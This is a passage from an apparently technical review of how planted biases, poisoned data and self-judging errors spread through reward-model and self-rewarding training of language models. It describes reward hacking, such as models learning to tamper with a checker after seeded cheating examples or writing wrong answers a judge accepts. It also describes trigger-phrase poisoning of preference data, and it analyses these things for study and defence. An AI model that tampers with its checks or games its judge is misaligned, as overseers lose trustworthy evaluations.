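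Exploiting a planted bias reduced the policy's ability. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, training without a planted bias raised Qwen3-4B's score from 31.7 to 33.3 per cent, while training with any of the three exploited biases left it below its starting score. On the health test, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4 per cent. The lexical and tone biases cancelled most of that gain, and self-praise left the policy 6.7 points below its starting score. Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, often showed little or no damage. The self-praising instruction model scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features the policy had learned also raised its scores from the comparing model.

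The planted bias did not pass into the policy's answers in two of the eight settings: the tone bias on instruction tasks and the format bias on health questions. The biased and clean rewards stayed close until the end of training. The researchers suggest that the policy seldom wrote blessings when following instructions, or rigid formats when answering health questions, and might have learned to earn the bonus with more training. That fits the contrast condition, but they did not extend the runs to test it.

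*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with an experiment that involved no judge. The researchers gave models arithmetic puzzles together with the program that checked the solutions, and rewarded them for passing the check. A model could pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files. Six of eight models never learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then finetuned those six on about 15,600 worked solutions, of which 1.2 per cent involved cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The models still almost never cheated at the start, but the cheating rates of two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, rose to peaks of 80 to 90 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B still didn't learn to cheat. In the two Qwen models, a few examples were evidently enough to make cheating occur often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

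In a follow-up with 2,000 finetuning examples, cheating appeared sooner when 10 or 20 per cent of the examples were bad than when 5 per cent were. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. But because the dataset size was fixed, the number of bad examples rose with their share, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

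Once a feature starts to spread, it may be detectable in the training logs. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the answers and total rewards from the six exploited runs, but not the clean scores or the name of the bias. The best version of the agent placed the start of exploitation within the range given by their thresholds in four runs, and at most six steps too early in the other two. A simpler monitor that examined a fixed sample of steps missed the exploitation in three runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

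### When the better answers carry the bias

A feature can spread without any bonus if the policy's good answers contain it and its bad answers don't. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-7B to create such a policy. When a prompt contained the common phrase "can you", the policy was meant to give, equally often, either a helpful answer that kept mentioning "AI" whatever the subject, or an unhelpful or harmful answer that didn't mention it. In practice, "AI" appeared in 42.4 per cent of answers to prompts with the phrase and 11.8 per cent of answers to prompts without it.

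The policy then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt formed a preference pair. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time.

The labels still favoured the word. Only the chosen answer contained it in 41.21 per cent of pairs (about 2,110), and only the rejected answer did in 0.12 per cent (about 6). Given how often the policy used the word, each figure would have been at most about 13 per cent if the labels had been unrelated to it. Human raters produced a similar split on a smaller sample, with 36.05 per cent against 1.31 per cent.

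Training on these pairs raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 0.194 to 1.00, whether the training used DPO or PPO with a separate reward model. GPT-4.1 also judged the answers to be better after training. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers, with no further training of the policy, raised the share from 0.20 to 0.60.

In this experiment, measuring the labeller's bias would have wrongly suggested that the word would not spread. On matched answers, the kind of test that $b_t$ uses, GPT-4.1 preferred the answers without the word. The frequency $f_t$ still rose to 100 per cent, because the answers in the actual preference pairs also differed in quality, and a pair records which answer won but not why.

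The bias then passed from the labels into the reward model. The trained reward model scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9 per cent of matched pairs, although the labeller had preferred answers without it. The reward implied by the DPO-trained policy favoured the answer with the word in 74.4 per cent of pairs.

Hahm and colleagues had made the bad answers very bad, and some told users to do dangerous things. To test how much this mattered, they trained two more policies. In the first, answers with the word were only slightly better than those without it. Only the chosen answer contained the word in 22.56 per cent of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.66 per cent. Picking the best of 16 answers raised the word's frequency from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent. In the second policy, answers with and without the word were about equally good. Only the chosen answer contained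 the word in 5.74 per cent of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 9.21 per cent. Selection did not make the word more common. The spread therefore depended on the link between the word and quality, and a weak link was enough. These controls only selected among finished answers, so they don't show how much training would have spread the word when the link was weak.

Replacing the reward model did not help either. In matched pairs, four public reward models not trained on the tampered data chose the answer containing "AI" only 13 to 30 per cent of the time. Using them to choose among the policy's own answers still made the word more common, because the answers containing it were better, so a judge can spread a bias it does not have. A remedy would have to break the link between the word and quality, for example by training the policy on good answers without the word.

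The reverse arrangement, a biased reward model and a clean policy, had a smaller effect. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on the tampered pairs and used them on two models in which the word had no special connection with good answers. At the point where answer quality peaked, the word's frequency had risen from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B. These models differ from the original in size and training, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the bias spreads most when the policy itself links the word with good answers.

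One defence they tried averages the weights of several reward models trained from the same start with different settings, similar to the model merging that worked for Tong and colleagues. The averaged model preferred "AI" in 96.8 per cent of matched pairs, more than the ordinary reward model did, and the word again appeared in every answer. All the reward models had learned from the same tampered pairs, so the average included no clean model. Two other kinds of reward model limited the word to at most 59 and 67 per cent of answers, but much of the improvement in quality was also lost.

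The policy in these experiments was built to misbehave, and the paper leaves open whether ordinary training ever produces such a strong link. But a similar link could form without an attacker wherever a model has learned a skill and a habit from the same source.

### Five rounds of new labels

Hahm and colleagues also repeated the process for five rounds to see whether fresh labels would correct the bias. In each new round, the best model from the previous round answered 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers. The researchers added the resulting pairs to the earlier ones, trained a new reward model on the whole set, and used that reward model to train the initial policy again.

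| Round | Only the chosen answer has "AI" (%) | Both have it (%) | Neither has it (%) | Only the rejected answer has it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.21 | 3.12 | 55.55 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 28.52 | 34.38 | 37.03 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 22.48 | 49.69 | 27.77 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 18.32 | 59.41 | 22.22 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 16.88 | 64.52 | 18.56 | 0.04 |

In rounds two and three, the word "AI" spread through the policy's answers about as fast as in round one. It spread more slowly in round four and much less in round five. The researchers attribute the slowdown to a loss of contrast. By the end of a round, nearly every answer from the best model contained "AI", so nearly every new pair had the word in both answers, and the reward model could not learn to prefer it from those pairs.

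But the new pairs only diluted the old ones. The shares in the table fit a single collection that grew from 5,120 pairs to 15,360. If the pairs did accumulate this way, those in which only the chosen answer had the word rose from about 2,110 to 2,590, while those with the word in both answers rose from 160 to 9,910. The round-five reward model was still trained on all the pairs that had misled the round-one model, mixed with many more that were neutral about the word.

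Dilution may be only part of the explanation. In a separate test, the researchers mixed tampered pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, and a 5 per cent share was enough to spread the planted word about as strongly as the original data had. In round five the share was still nearly 17 per cent. The two tests differ, since the first selected among finished answers and the five-round experiment trained the policy. Still, the reward model may have become a weaker guide in general. When the bias fell in round five, the quality of the answers also improved more slowly.

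Loss of contrast is the clearest way a bias has faded over repeated rounds in these experiments, but the fading depended on two features of the set-up. The labeller, GPT-4.1, stayed the same throughout and did not favour the word. Each round also restarted from the initial policy, which used the word in about a fifth of its answers, instead of continuing from the previous round's policy.

A self-rewarding loop normally continues from the last model. If that model already used the word in every answer, there would be no contrast between answers with and without it. The habit would remain, and any later judge would have no answers without the word to choose in order to correct it. The same process that made the bias fade in Hahm and colleagues' fifth round would probably make it persist in such a loop.

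Counting only whether a word appears can also make the contrast between answers seem to vanish too soon. Two answers may both contain "AI", but if one uses it once and the other uses it in every sentence, a judge could still favour the second. In an example from the end of PPO training, the policy used the word excessively. Length is the extreme case, because every answer has some length and there is nearly always a longer one.

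### What shared weights might change

No experiment has repeated CHERRL or alignment tampering with a judge that shares the policy's weights, so what follows is inference.

The main difference from CHERRL, which held the bonus at 0.5, is that in self-rewarding training the bonus could change from round to round. If it grew, the answer with the phrase would win some pairs in which it was clearly worse. If it shrank after the phrase had spread, the answers might not change much, since few would lack the phrase.

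Even a constant bonus could have more effect as the loop continues. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang and colleagues attribute the shrinking quality gap between chosen and rejected answers to the policy's answers becoming less varied. Suppose the judge's scores for two answers follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of one point, and a phrase in one answer adds half a point to its score. That answer wins 64 per cent of the time. If less varied answers reduce the standard deviation to a quarter of a point, it wins 92 per cent of the time. The effect would last only while some answers lacked the phrase.

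An attacker who supplied the starting weights would poison both the policy and the judge, and could therefore avoid the obstacle that probably protected two of the CHERRL settings. Reinforcement would be strongest if the phrase appeared in about half the answers to each prompt. If the model already used the phrase in every answer, the attacker would not need reinforcement, as long as training didn't remove the phrase.

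The tampering experiment relied on a labeller that could tell good answers from bad. A self-judging model might be worse at this, especially early on, and would then link the word "AI" to quality less reliably, which could slow the spread of the bias. But a model finetuned on answers in which "AI" always accompanied good advice might also have learned to treat the word as a sign of quality, and there would be no outside labeller to disagree.

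Loops that score answers by implicit reward, as DICE and CREAM do, would probably pass the bias on more directly. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the implicit reward already favoured "AI" after one run of DPO, so such a loop would begin its next round with a biased judge. A loop that prompts the model for a score might not have a biased judge, since explicit scores and implicit rewards agreed little in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

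*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) describes a related problem in reinforcement learning where the reward depends on the model's own confidence. The paper reports that the model gives too much reward to its confident mistakes, which pushes later rewards even higher. Combining rewards from several models reduced the problem. This is some evidence that errors can compound when the reward changes with the policy, though the bias arose without an attacker and concerned correctness rather than a phrase.

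Kim and Choi's experiment provides the evidence on whether a shared origin helps a bias pass from judge to student. In it, a judge's favourite animal influenced its scores for meaningless text. When the judge was a frozen copy of the student's base model, altered by a prompt or by finetuning, the student's preferences moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings. The preferences of judges built on the other model family also affected their scores, but these judges favoured different strings, and the researchers detected no transfer.

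The shifts were small, about 7 per cent in the relative likelihood of two animals' names, and in several settings the student's choice of animal barely changed. A common origin for the judge and policy may also matter less when the bias favours a visible feature. CHERRL's policy and judges were different models, yet the policy learned to write "feel free" because the judge rewarded that phrase directly. When the link between the scored text and the preference is hidden, the judge and policy may need similar weights for the score to push the policy in the intended direction.

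Evidence also suggests that a model's writing can change a lot without a similar change in its judging. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through finetuning and DPO. They measured how predictable each version's short stories were to a model from the other family, and how much each version favoured predictable stories as a judge. By the end of DPO, the stories had become 7 per cent more predictable per token in OLMo-2 and 24 per cent in Zephyr. When the judges chose the better of two stories, the researchers estimated that none had become even one percentage point more likely to pick the more predictable one. With only ten writing prompts, they could not rule out an increase of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

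These models did not train on their own judgments, and the judges read only stories from the other family. The result still weakens the assumption that a habit in a model's answers will quickly become a preference in its scores. It doesn't show that the judges are safe, because the same training made them more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the stories appeared. Since Nik Khah and Bahreini found that one bias hardly changed while these two grew, measuring one bias is a poor guide to how training would affect a judge's preference for a planted phrase.

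## What a mathematical model of the loop predicts

No experiment has followed a planted bias through a loop in which the judge changes with the policy, but mathematics can show what to expect from a simplified loop. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves several results about one. (These are not the Fu and colleagues who studied distillation.) The paper concludes that repeated rounds overcome a poor start, and that this guards against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. Its equations support the first conclusion only if a poor start means a lack of confidence, and they give no reason to expect a confident bias to fade.

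### The model's own probability as the reward

In this loop the judge writes no verdict and follows no rubric. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

$$r_t(y|x) = \log \pi_t(y|x).$$

An answer the model would write half the time scores −0.69, and one it would write once in a hundred times scores −4.61.

The reward comes from *Self-Improvement in Language Models* by Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), who call it stylised and analyse a single round of training. They observe that models often recognise a good answer more easily than they produce one. Training a model on its own assessments can therefore bring out knowledge it already has, although it can't create new information. The same training could also bring out a planted preference, because the model already has that too.

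In each round, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_t(y|x)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

The penalty applies to movement away from $\pi_t$, the model that began the round, so the reference model moves forward with the policy.

In the formula above, the penalty weight is $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty. The DPO loss and Fu and colleagues' own proofs instead use $\beta$ as the penalty weight itself. The calculations below all follow the formula above, so a $\beta$ of 0.5 is a weight of 2, and the weight of 0.1 in Yuan and colleagues' experiments would be a $\beta$ of 10.

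### What fades and what stays

Fu and colleagues measure a model's confidence by its policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)|x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's favourite answer to prompt $x$, the one it finds most probable. If the favourite has a probability of 50 per cent on every prompt, $\kappa$ is 2. If it has 1 per cent, $\kappa$ is 100. Long answers raise the number quickly. A favourite of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.003 per cent, which makes $\kappa$ about 38,000.

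One theorem concerns a single round of training on $n$ examples. It counts a prompt as a failure if the trained model gives its own favourite answer a probability of one half or less. In the hardest cases, the share of failures is at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce. If $\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|$ is 1 per cent of $n$, the model fails on roughly 10 per cent of prompts, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors.

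One half is a natural threshold because greedy decoding, in which a model always writes the most probable next token, always produces an answer that has more than half the probability. Below that, it can miss even the most probable answer. For example, if one answer starts with "A" and has a probability of 40 per cent, while two others start with "B" and have 30 per cent each, greedy decoding starts with "B", which has 60 per cent in total.

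This definition of failure does not depend on correctness, so a model that gives 99 per cent of its probability to a false or poisoned answer counts as a success.

The main theorem covers $T$ rounds. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}\,\right).$$

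Here $c$ is the lowest probability of any favourite answer, on any prompt and in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite and its runner-up. Only the term with $\kappa_0$ depends explicitly on the starting model's confidence, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. If $n$ is 10,000 and $c$ is 0.01, each extra round divides that term by about 3.3.

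The decay can do no more than halve the bound. Since $c$ covers the starting model as well, $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$, so the term that fades is never larger than the term that stays.

The proof reveals more about bias than the theorem does. To show that the new model is confident, Fu and colleagues bound the share of prompts on which it gives too little probability to the *previous* model's favourite (most probable) answer. An answer with more than half the probability must be the new model's favourite too, so the new model becomes confident by concentrating on the old favourite. The training rounds therefore make the starting model more confident without changing its favourite answer. If that favourite was a poisoned answer, then by the same argument the poisoned answer should come to dominate.

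*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for another reward, which gives one point to each answer that matches the most common answer among the model's own attempts. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the policy converges on the answer that was most common at the start, provided that this answer remains the most common and every update makes some progress. In their tests of a confidence reward on single mathematics problems, 22 of 25 runs strengthened the model's initial preference.

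### The exact update

The objective also has an exact solution, which shows the size of the effect. For a single prompt, the reward and the penalty combine into

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)^{1+\beta}}.$$

This is largest when $\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_t^{1+\beta}$, so the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) = \frac{\pi_t(y|x)^{1+\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_t(y'|x)^{1+\beta}}.$$

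Raising probabilities to a power above one and rescaling them widens the gaps between them. When there are only two possible answers, each round multiplies the log-odds of one of them, $L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $1+\beta$. The log-odds are zero at 50 per cent. With $\beta = 0.5$, the percentages change as follows.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that starts ahead (%) | 60 | 65 | 71 | 80 | 89 | 96 |
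| Its rival (%) | 40 | 35 | 29 | 20 | 11 | 4 |

If the answer that starts ahead is the planted one, the sound answer is the one that falls to 4 per cent.

Some of this growth occurs because the judge changes with the policy. If a frozen copy of the starting model scored the answers in every round, each round would add $\beta L_0$ to the log-odds instead of multiplying them, and the leading answer would reach 81 per cent after five rounds instead of 96 per cent.

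The theorem assumes much faster change than this. Its proof requires a penalty weight of at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.01 for $n = 10{,}000$ examples and makes the exponent about 101. One exact round would then raise an answer's probability from 51 per cent to 98 per cent, so later rounds could change little.

The update works on whole answers, so a planted phrase can be common and still disappear if it doesn't occur in the most probable individual answers. Suppose a phrase occurs in ten different answers, each with a probability of 6 per cent, and a single answer without the phrase has the remaining 40 per cent. After two rounds with $\beta = 0.5$, the proportion of answers containing the phrase drops from 60 per cent to 12.

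Length also matters, because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. He et al. derive the update for a reward that instead averages the log-probability over the tokens. In the notation used here, the exponent for an answer of $|y|$ tokens becomes $1+\beta/|y|$. With 500 tokens and a $\beta$ of 0.5, the exponent is 1.001, so the same $\beta$ sharpens the policy far more slowly.

### Adding a planted bonus

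Fu and colleagues do not include a planted bias, but it is easy to add one. In the following illustration, which is not from their paper, one answer contains a favoured phrase and its only rival does not. The judge adds a constant bonus $b$ to the log-probability of the answer with the phrase. If $L$ stands for that answer's log-odds, each round gives $L_{t+1} = L_t + \beta(L_t + b)$, and after $T$ rounds

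$$L_T = (1+\beta)^T (L_0 + b) - b.$$

The phrase takes over if $L_0 + b$ is positive and dies out if it is negative. The threshold is $L_0 = -b$, which for a bonus of $b = 1$ is a starting frequency of about 27 per cent. The table uses that bonus and a $\beta$ of 0.5.

| Round | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase starts above the threshold (%) | 30 | 34 | 44 | 68 | 95 |
| Phrase starts below the threshold (%) | 20 | 13 | 5 | 0.4 | below 0.01 |

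The rise is slow at first. Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds of self-judged training, and in two rounds this phrase would gain 4 percentage points, which a researcher could easily take for noise.

The threshold exists because the judge also rewards outputs to which the model already assigns high probability. An outside judge that gave only the same bonus would add $\beta b$ to the log-odds every round, from any starting point. The phrase that starts at 20 per cent would then reach 93 per cent after eight rounds. Rewarding the model's own confidence therefore works against a planted phrase while it is rare and reinforces it once it is common.

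A phrase that occurs in one answer in a thousand would need a bonus of more than 6.9 to clear the threshold, unless someone had already made it more common by tampering with the starting weights.

The same equation shows how much the timing of a repair matters. If the developer removes the bonus after four rounds, the phrase that started at 30 per cent has reached 44 per cent. The answer without it is still more likely, so the phrase dies out. One round later the phrase is at 54 per cent, and removing the bonus no longer helps, because the model's confidence in the answer that is now more likely is enough to keep the phrase spreading.

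### When the judge loses its bias

Rewarding a model's confidence can reinforce its mistakes as well as its correct answers. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* reports controlled arithmetic experiments in which tying the reward more closely to the model's own predictions strengthened correct updates when the model's most common answer was right, and incorrect updates when that answer was wrong.

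Now suppose the judge's score depends only on the phrase, not on confidence, and the bonus for the phrase starts at 1 and halves each round. With $\beta = 0.5$, the log-odds of the phrase rise by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on, for a total of 1.0. After eight rounds the bonus is down to 0.004, but the policy's log-odds are still almost 1.0 higher than at the start. A phrase that began in 30 per cent of answers ends in 54 per cent and stays there.

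The judge's bias $b_t$ has disappeared, while the frequency $f_t$ has risen and stayed high. A developer who tested only the judge would conclude that the problem had gone away. The policy would slowly drop the phrase only if the phrase made answers worse and a sound judge scored them lower.

The result also depends on the reference model. If every round penalised movement away from the *original* model, the best policy in each round would have log-odds of $L_0$ plus $\beta$ times the current bonus. The phrase would then return to 30 per cent as the bonus faded. Updating the reference model each round makes the effect of a temporary bias last.

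### What the equations leave out

The equations' largest omission is the written judgment. Zhou and colleagues found that a language model's written scores can differ widely from the preferences implied by its probabilities. The equations therefore describe loops that score answers by some form of probability better than they describe the original self-rewarding loop.

The exact update also assumes that training covers every possible answer. Real training uses a small sample in which a rare phrase seldom appears, so even an enormous bonus for that phrase may never be applied. Fu and colleagues' theorems allow for finite samples but assume that the model can represent the best policy exactly. The researchers work out one concrete case, in which the scores behind the probabilities are a linear function of fixed features, and they acknowledge that extending the guarantees to the Transformer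 networks behind current language models is an open problem.

Finally, the exact update treats each prompt separately, whereas in a network, training on one prompt changes the answers to others. He and colleagues found that a model's answers to two problems outside its training set went from wrong to right after it trained on problems where it mostly rewarded its own mistakes. A planted phrase could similarly spread from prompts where it starts above the threshold to prompts where it starts below, or ordinary answers could spread in the opposite direction. Experiments would be needed to determine which effect is stronger.

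### Retraining on adversarially selected images

Poison can also build up over rounds when the selection comes from outside the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that keeps retraining an image generator on the outputs its users pick, while a competitor pays some of those users to pick badly. Let $r(x)$ be the honest users' reward for image $x$, $\tilde r(x)$ the malicious users' reward, and $\phi$ the share of malicious users. If users choose from a very large number of images, the next model produces image $x$ with probability

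$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right].$$

As in the language-model loop, each round multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the score. Here, however, the score does not depend on the model's confidence.

Wei and Zhang prove upper and lower bounds on how much the honest users' average reward, measured as $e^{r}$, changes in a round. For a large choice of images, the lower bound on the change is

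$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_{\max}}} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[e^{r}, e^{\tilde r}]}{e^{\tilde r_{\min}}}.$$

The variance is never negative, so honest selection either raises the average or leaves it unchanged. The covariance shows whether malicious users tend to reward the images that honest users like. The average can fall only if the covariance is negative.

A negative covariance doesn't make decline certain. In an invented example, two kinds of image start out equally common. Honest users give one kind a weight of 3 and the other a weight of 1, and malicious users do the reverse. If 20 per cent of users are malicious, the kind honest users prefer rises to 65 per cent of images after one round and eventually takes over completely. If 30 per cent are malicious, it levels off at 90 per cent.

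Two later papers examine other kinds of selection. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) note that selecting by one fixed reward tends to narrow a model's outputs to a small set, and prove that selecting by several rewards can preserve variety under certain conditions. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) reports that when several models train on one another's outputs, more human selection can make a model less aligned with human preferences.

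Wei and Zhang tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 pictures in ten classes. They invented users who liked aeroplanes best, then cars, and so on down to trucks. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures and trained on a selected 25,000. With unaltered preferences, it gradually produced more aeroplanes. The attack reversed the preference labels on 20 per cent of picture pairs. An algorithm chose the pairs to make the covariance as negative as possible while keeping the altered preferences close enough to the real ones to avoid suspicion. The generator then drifted towards horses, ships and trucks, the users' three least favourite classes. The pictures remained recognisable, so a check on image quality would probably have missed the attack.

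Reversing 20 per cent of the labels did far more damage here than in the invented example, probably because the reversed labels were used to train a reward model that then made all the selections. A minority of bad labels could therefore distort every choice. Poisoned seed examples could have the same effect on a self-rewarding model, because they teach it to judge. The damage also depended on which pairs were reversed. When the researchers reversed 20 per cent of the labels at random, the results varied between runs, with the average reward rising in the later rounds of one run but gradually falling in another.

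Mixing real data into each round is a common remedy for loops that train on their own output. *The Alignment Game* (2025) analyses the opposite extreme, in which selected synthetic data eventually displaces the original data. When Wei and Zhang added real CIFAR-10 pictures in various proportions, the generator's output moved back towards the mix of classes in the real data, but not towards the classes that users preferred. The real pictures contained no information about those preferences, so they could dilute the attack but not correct it. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only a minimum average reward below that of the real data when the covariance is negative. That minimum falls as the share of real data shrinks.

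For a planted phrase, a developer might want only to return the model to the original data, but the share of that data in each round still matters. Suppose a phrase occurs in 1 per cent of human-written answers, and a biased outside judge adds 0.5 to its log-odds each round. The phrase levels off at about 3 per cent of the model's answers if half of every round's training data is human-written, but at about 75 per cent if only a tenth is.

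## Models that mark their own mathematics

A self-judge's mistakes are easy to detect in school mathematics because each problem has one correct numerical answer. Researchers can train a model on its own marks and use the answer key only to measure how far those marks drift from the truth. In the main experiments of this kind, the judges' errors arose without anyone planting them. The results therefore show how the training loop affects a judge's existing errors, and planted ones might behave differently.

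### Overrating without retraining

A model can overrate its own work more and more even when its weights never change. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had language models answer a question, then criticise and revise the answer for up to ten rounds. A revision replaced the old answer only if the model gave it a higher score. The researchers defined self-bias as the average score a model gives its own answers minus the average score they deserve.

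GPT-4's self-bias in translating from Yoruba to English rose from 8.06 to 14.6 points over ten rounds, measured against a human rater on a 25-point scale. Gemini's rose from 9.62 to 17.6. Self-bias also grew in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini on competition mathematics, measured against the correct answers.

Since the judge stayed the same, the growth must have come from selection. A revision that the model overrates is more likely to survive than one it marks fairly. Xu and colleagues found the same effect when a model picked the best of several translations, as a self-rewarding loop does to build its preference pairs. The self-bias of Llama 2 7B rose from 8.75 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32.

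Some of this would happen even with an unbiased judge. Suppose several answers are equally good and the judge's scores vary randomly around the right value, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of four scores is then about 1.0 point too high on average, and the highest of 32 is about 2.1 points too high. Self-rewarding training then teaches the model to write more answers like the ones it overrated.

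### A rising pass rate with flat accuracy

Chenyu Zhou tested that further step in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. (This is not the Zhou whose team compared written scores with implied rewards.) The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and school maths problems from GSM8K. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model then judged each answer without seeing the correct one, and DPO trained it on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer to the same question.

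Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning by switching off its thinking mode and requiring a short fixed format. This held accuracy to about a fifth, so the judge had many wrong answers to mark. Over two rounds, the share of answers the judge marked correct on 1,319 test problems rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs, while accuracy fell from 0.209 to 0.202.

A short derivation shows where the gap comes from. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $T$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts (its true-positive rate) and $F$ its false-positive rate. The accepted answers consist of $aT$ correct ones and $(1-a)F$ wrong ones, so the pass rate is

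$$p = aT + (1-a)F,$$

and subtracting $a$ gives the gap between the marks and the truth:

$$p - a = (1-a)F - a(1-T).$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. At the start, $a$ was 0.209, $T$ was 0.964 and $F$ was 0.651. The pass rate should therefore be $0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716$, which matches the measured value.

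The judge was unreliable before any training, with a gap of 0.507, and only 28 per cent of the answers it accepted were correct. If accepted and rejected answers were paired at random, both would be wrong in about 70 per cent of pairs. In real pairs both answers respond to the same question, which changes the figure somewhat, but many pairs must still have trained the model to prefer one wrong answer to another.

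Because $F$ can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed $1-a$. The table compares this ceiling, calculated from the starting accuracy, with the gap after training.

| Setting | Accuracy at start | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| 8 billion, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
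| 4 billion, step-by-step reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| 4 billion, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

In the first two settings the gap came close to its maximum, so further rounds could add little to it. Three longer runs of five rounds each were consistent with this. The judge's overrating grew quickly and then persisted, as the pass rate climbed to around 0.9 and stayed there while accuracy rose by an average of 0.024, less than the variation between runs.

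The last two settings are the high-accuracy controls. On the factual questions, the judge passed slightly fewer answers than were correct. With step-by-step reasoning, the judge accepted 54 per cent of wrong answers, but the gap between answers passed and answers correct stayed small because few answers were wrong. A small gap on easy problems is therefore poor evidence that a judge will be reliable on hard ones.

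Zhou also ran a control in which the answer key chose the pairs and everything else stayed the same. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap barely changed. When the judge chose the pairs, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from training on the judge's marks rather than from DPO alone. But 0.03 is a small gain for a model trained on correct labels. With its reasoning suppressed, the policy may have had little room to improve under any reward, so the flat accuracy is weaker evidence about self-rewarding training in general than it first appears.

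### Who changed, the policy or the judge

On a subset of 128 test problems, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65 per cent of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89 per cent after. The judge in training shared the policy's weights, so it might have become more lenient, but that can't explain the rise because the frozen copy didn't change. The policy had learned to write the kind of mistake that the judge already accepted. These mistakes had tidy working and wrong arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than the earlier ones, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result. A test of the judge's bias on a fixed set of answers might have shown no change.

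Judges from other companies also accepted more of the new mistakes. The table shows the share of the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers that each judge accepted in the run with the mildest effect.

| Judge | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
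| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

If the three judges in the panel had erred independently, they would have unanimously accepted about 47 per cent of the wrong answers after training. All three actually accepted 55 per cent, and 65 per cent when averaged over three runs. Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41 to 73 per cent, and that of a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel from 56 to 85 per cent.

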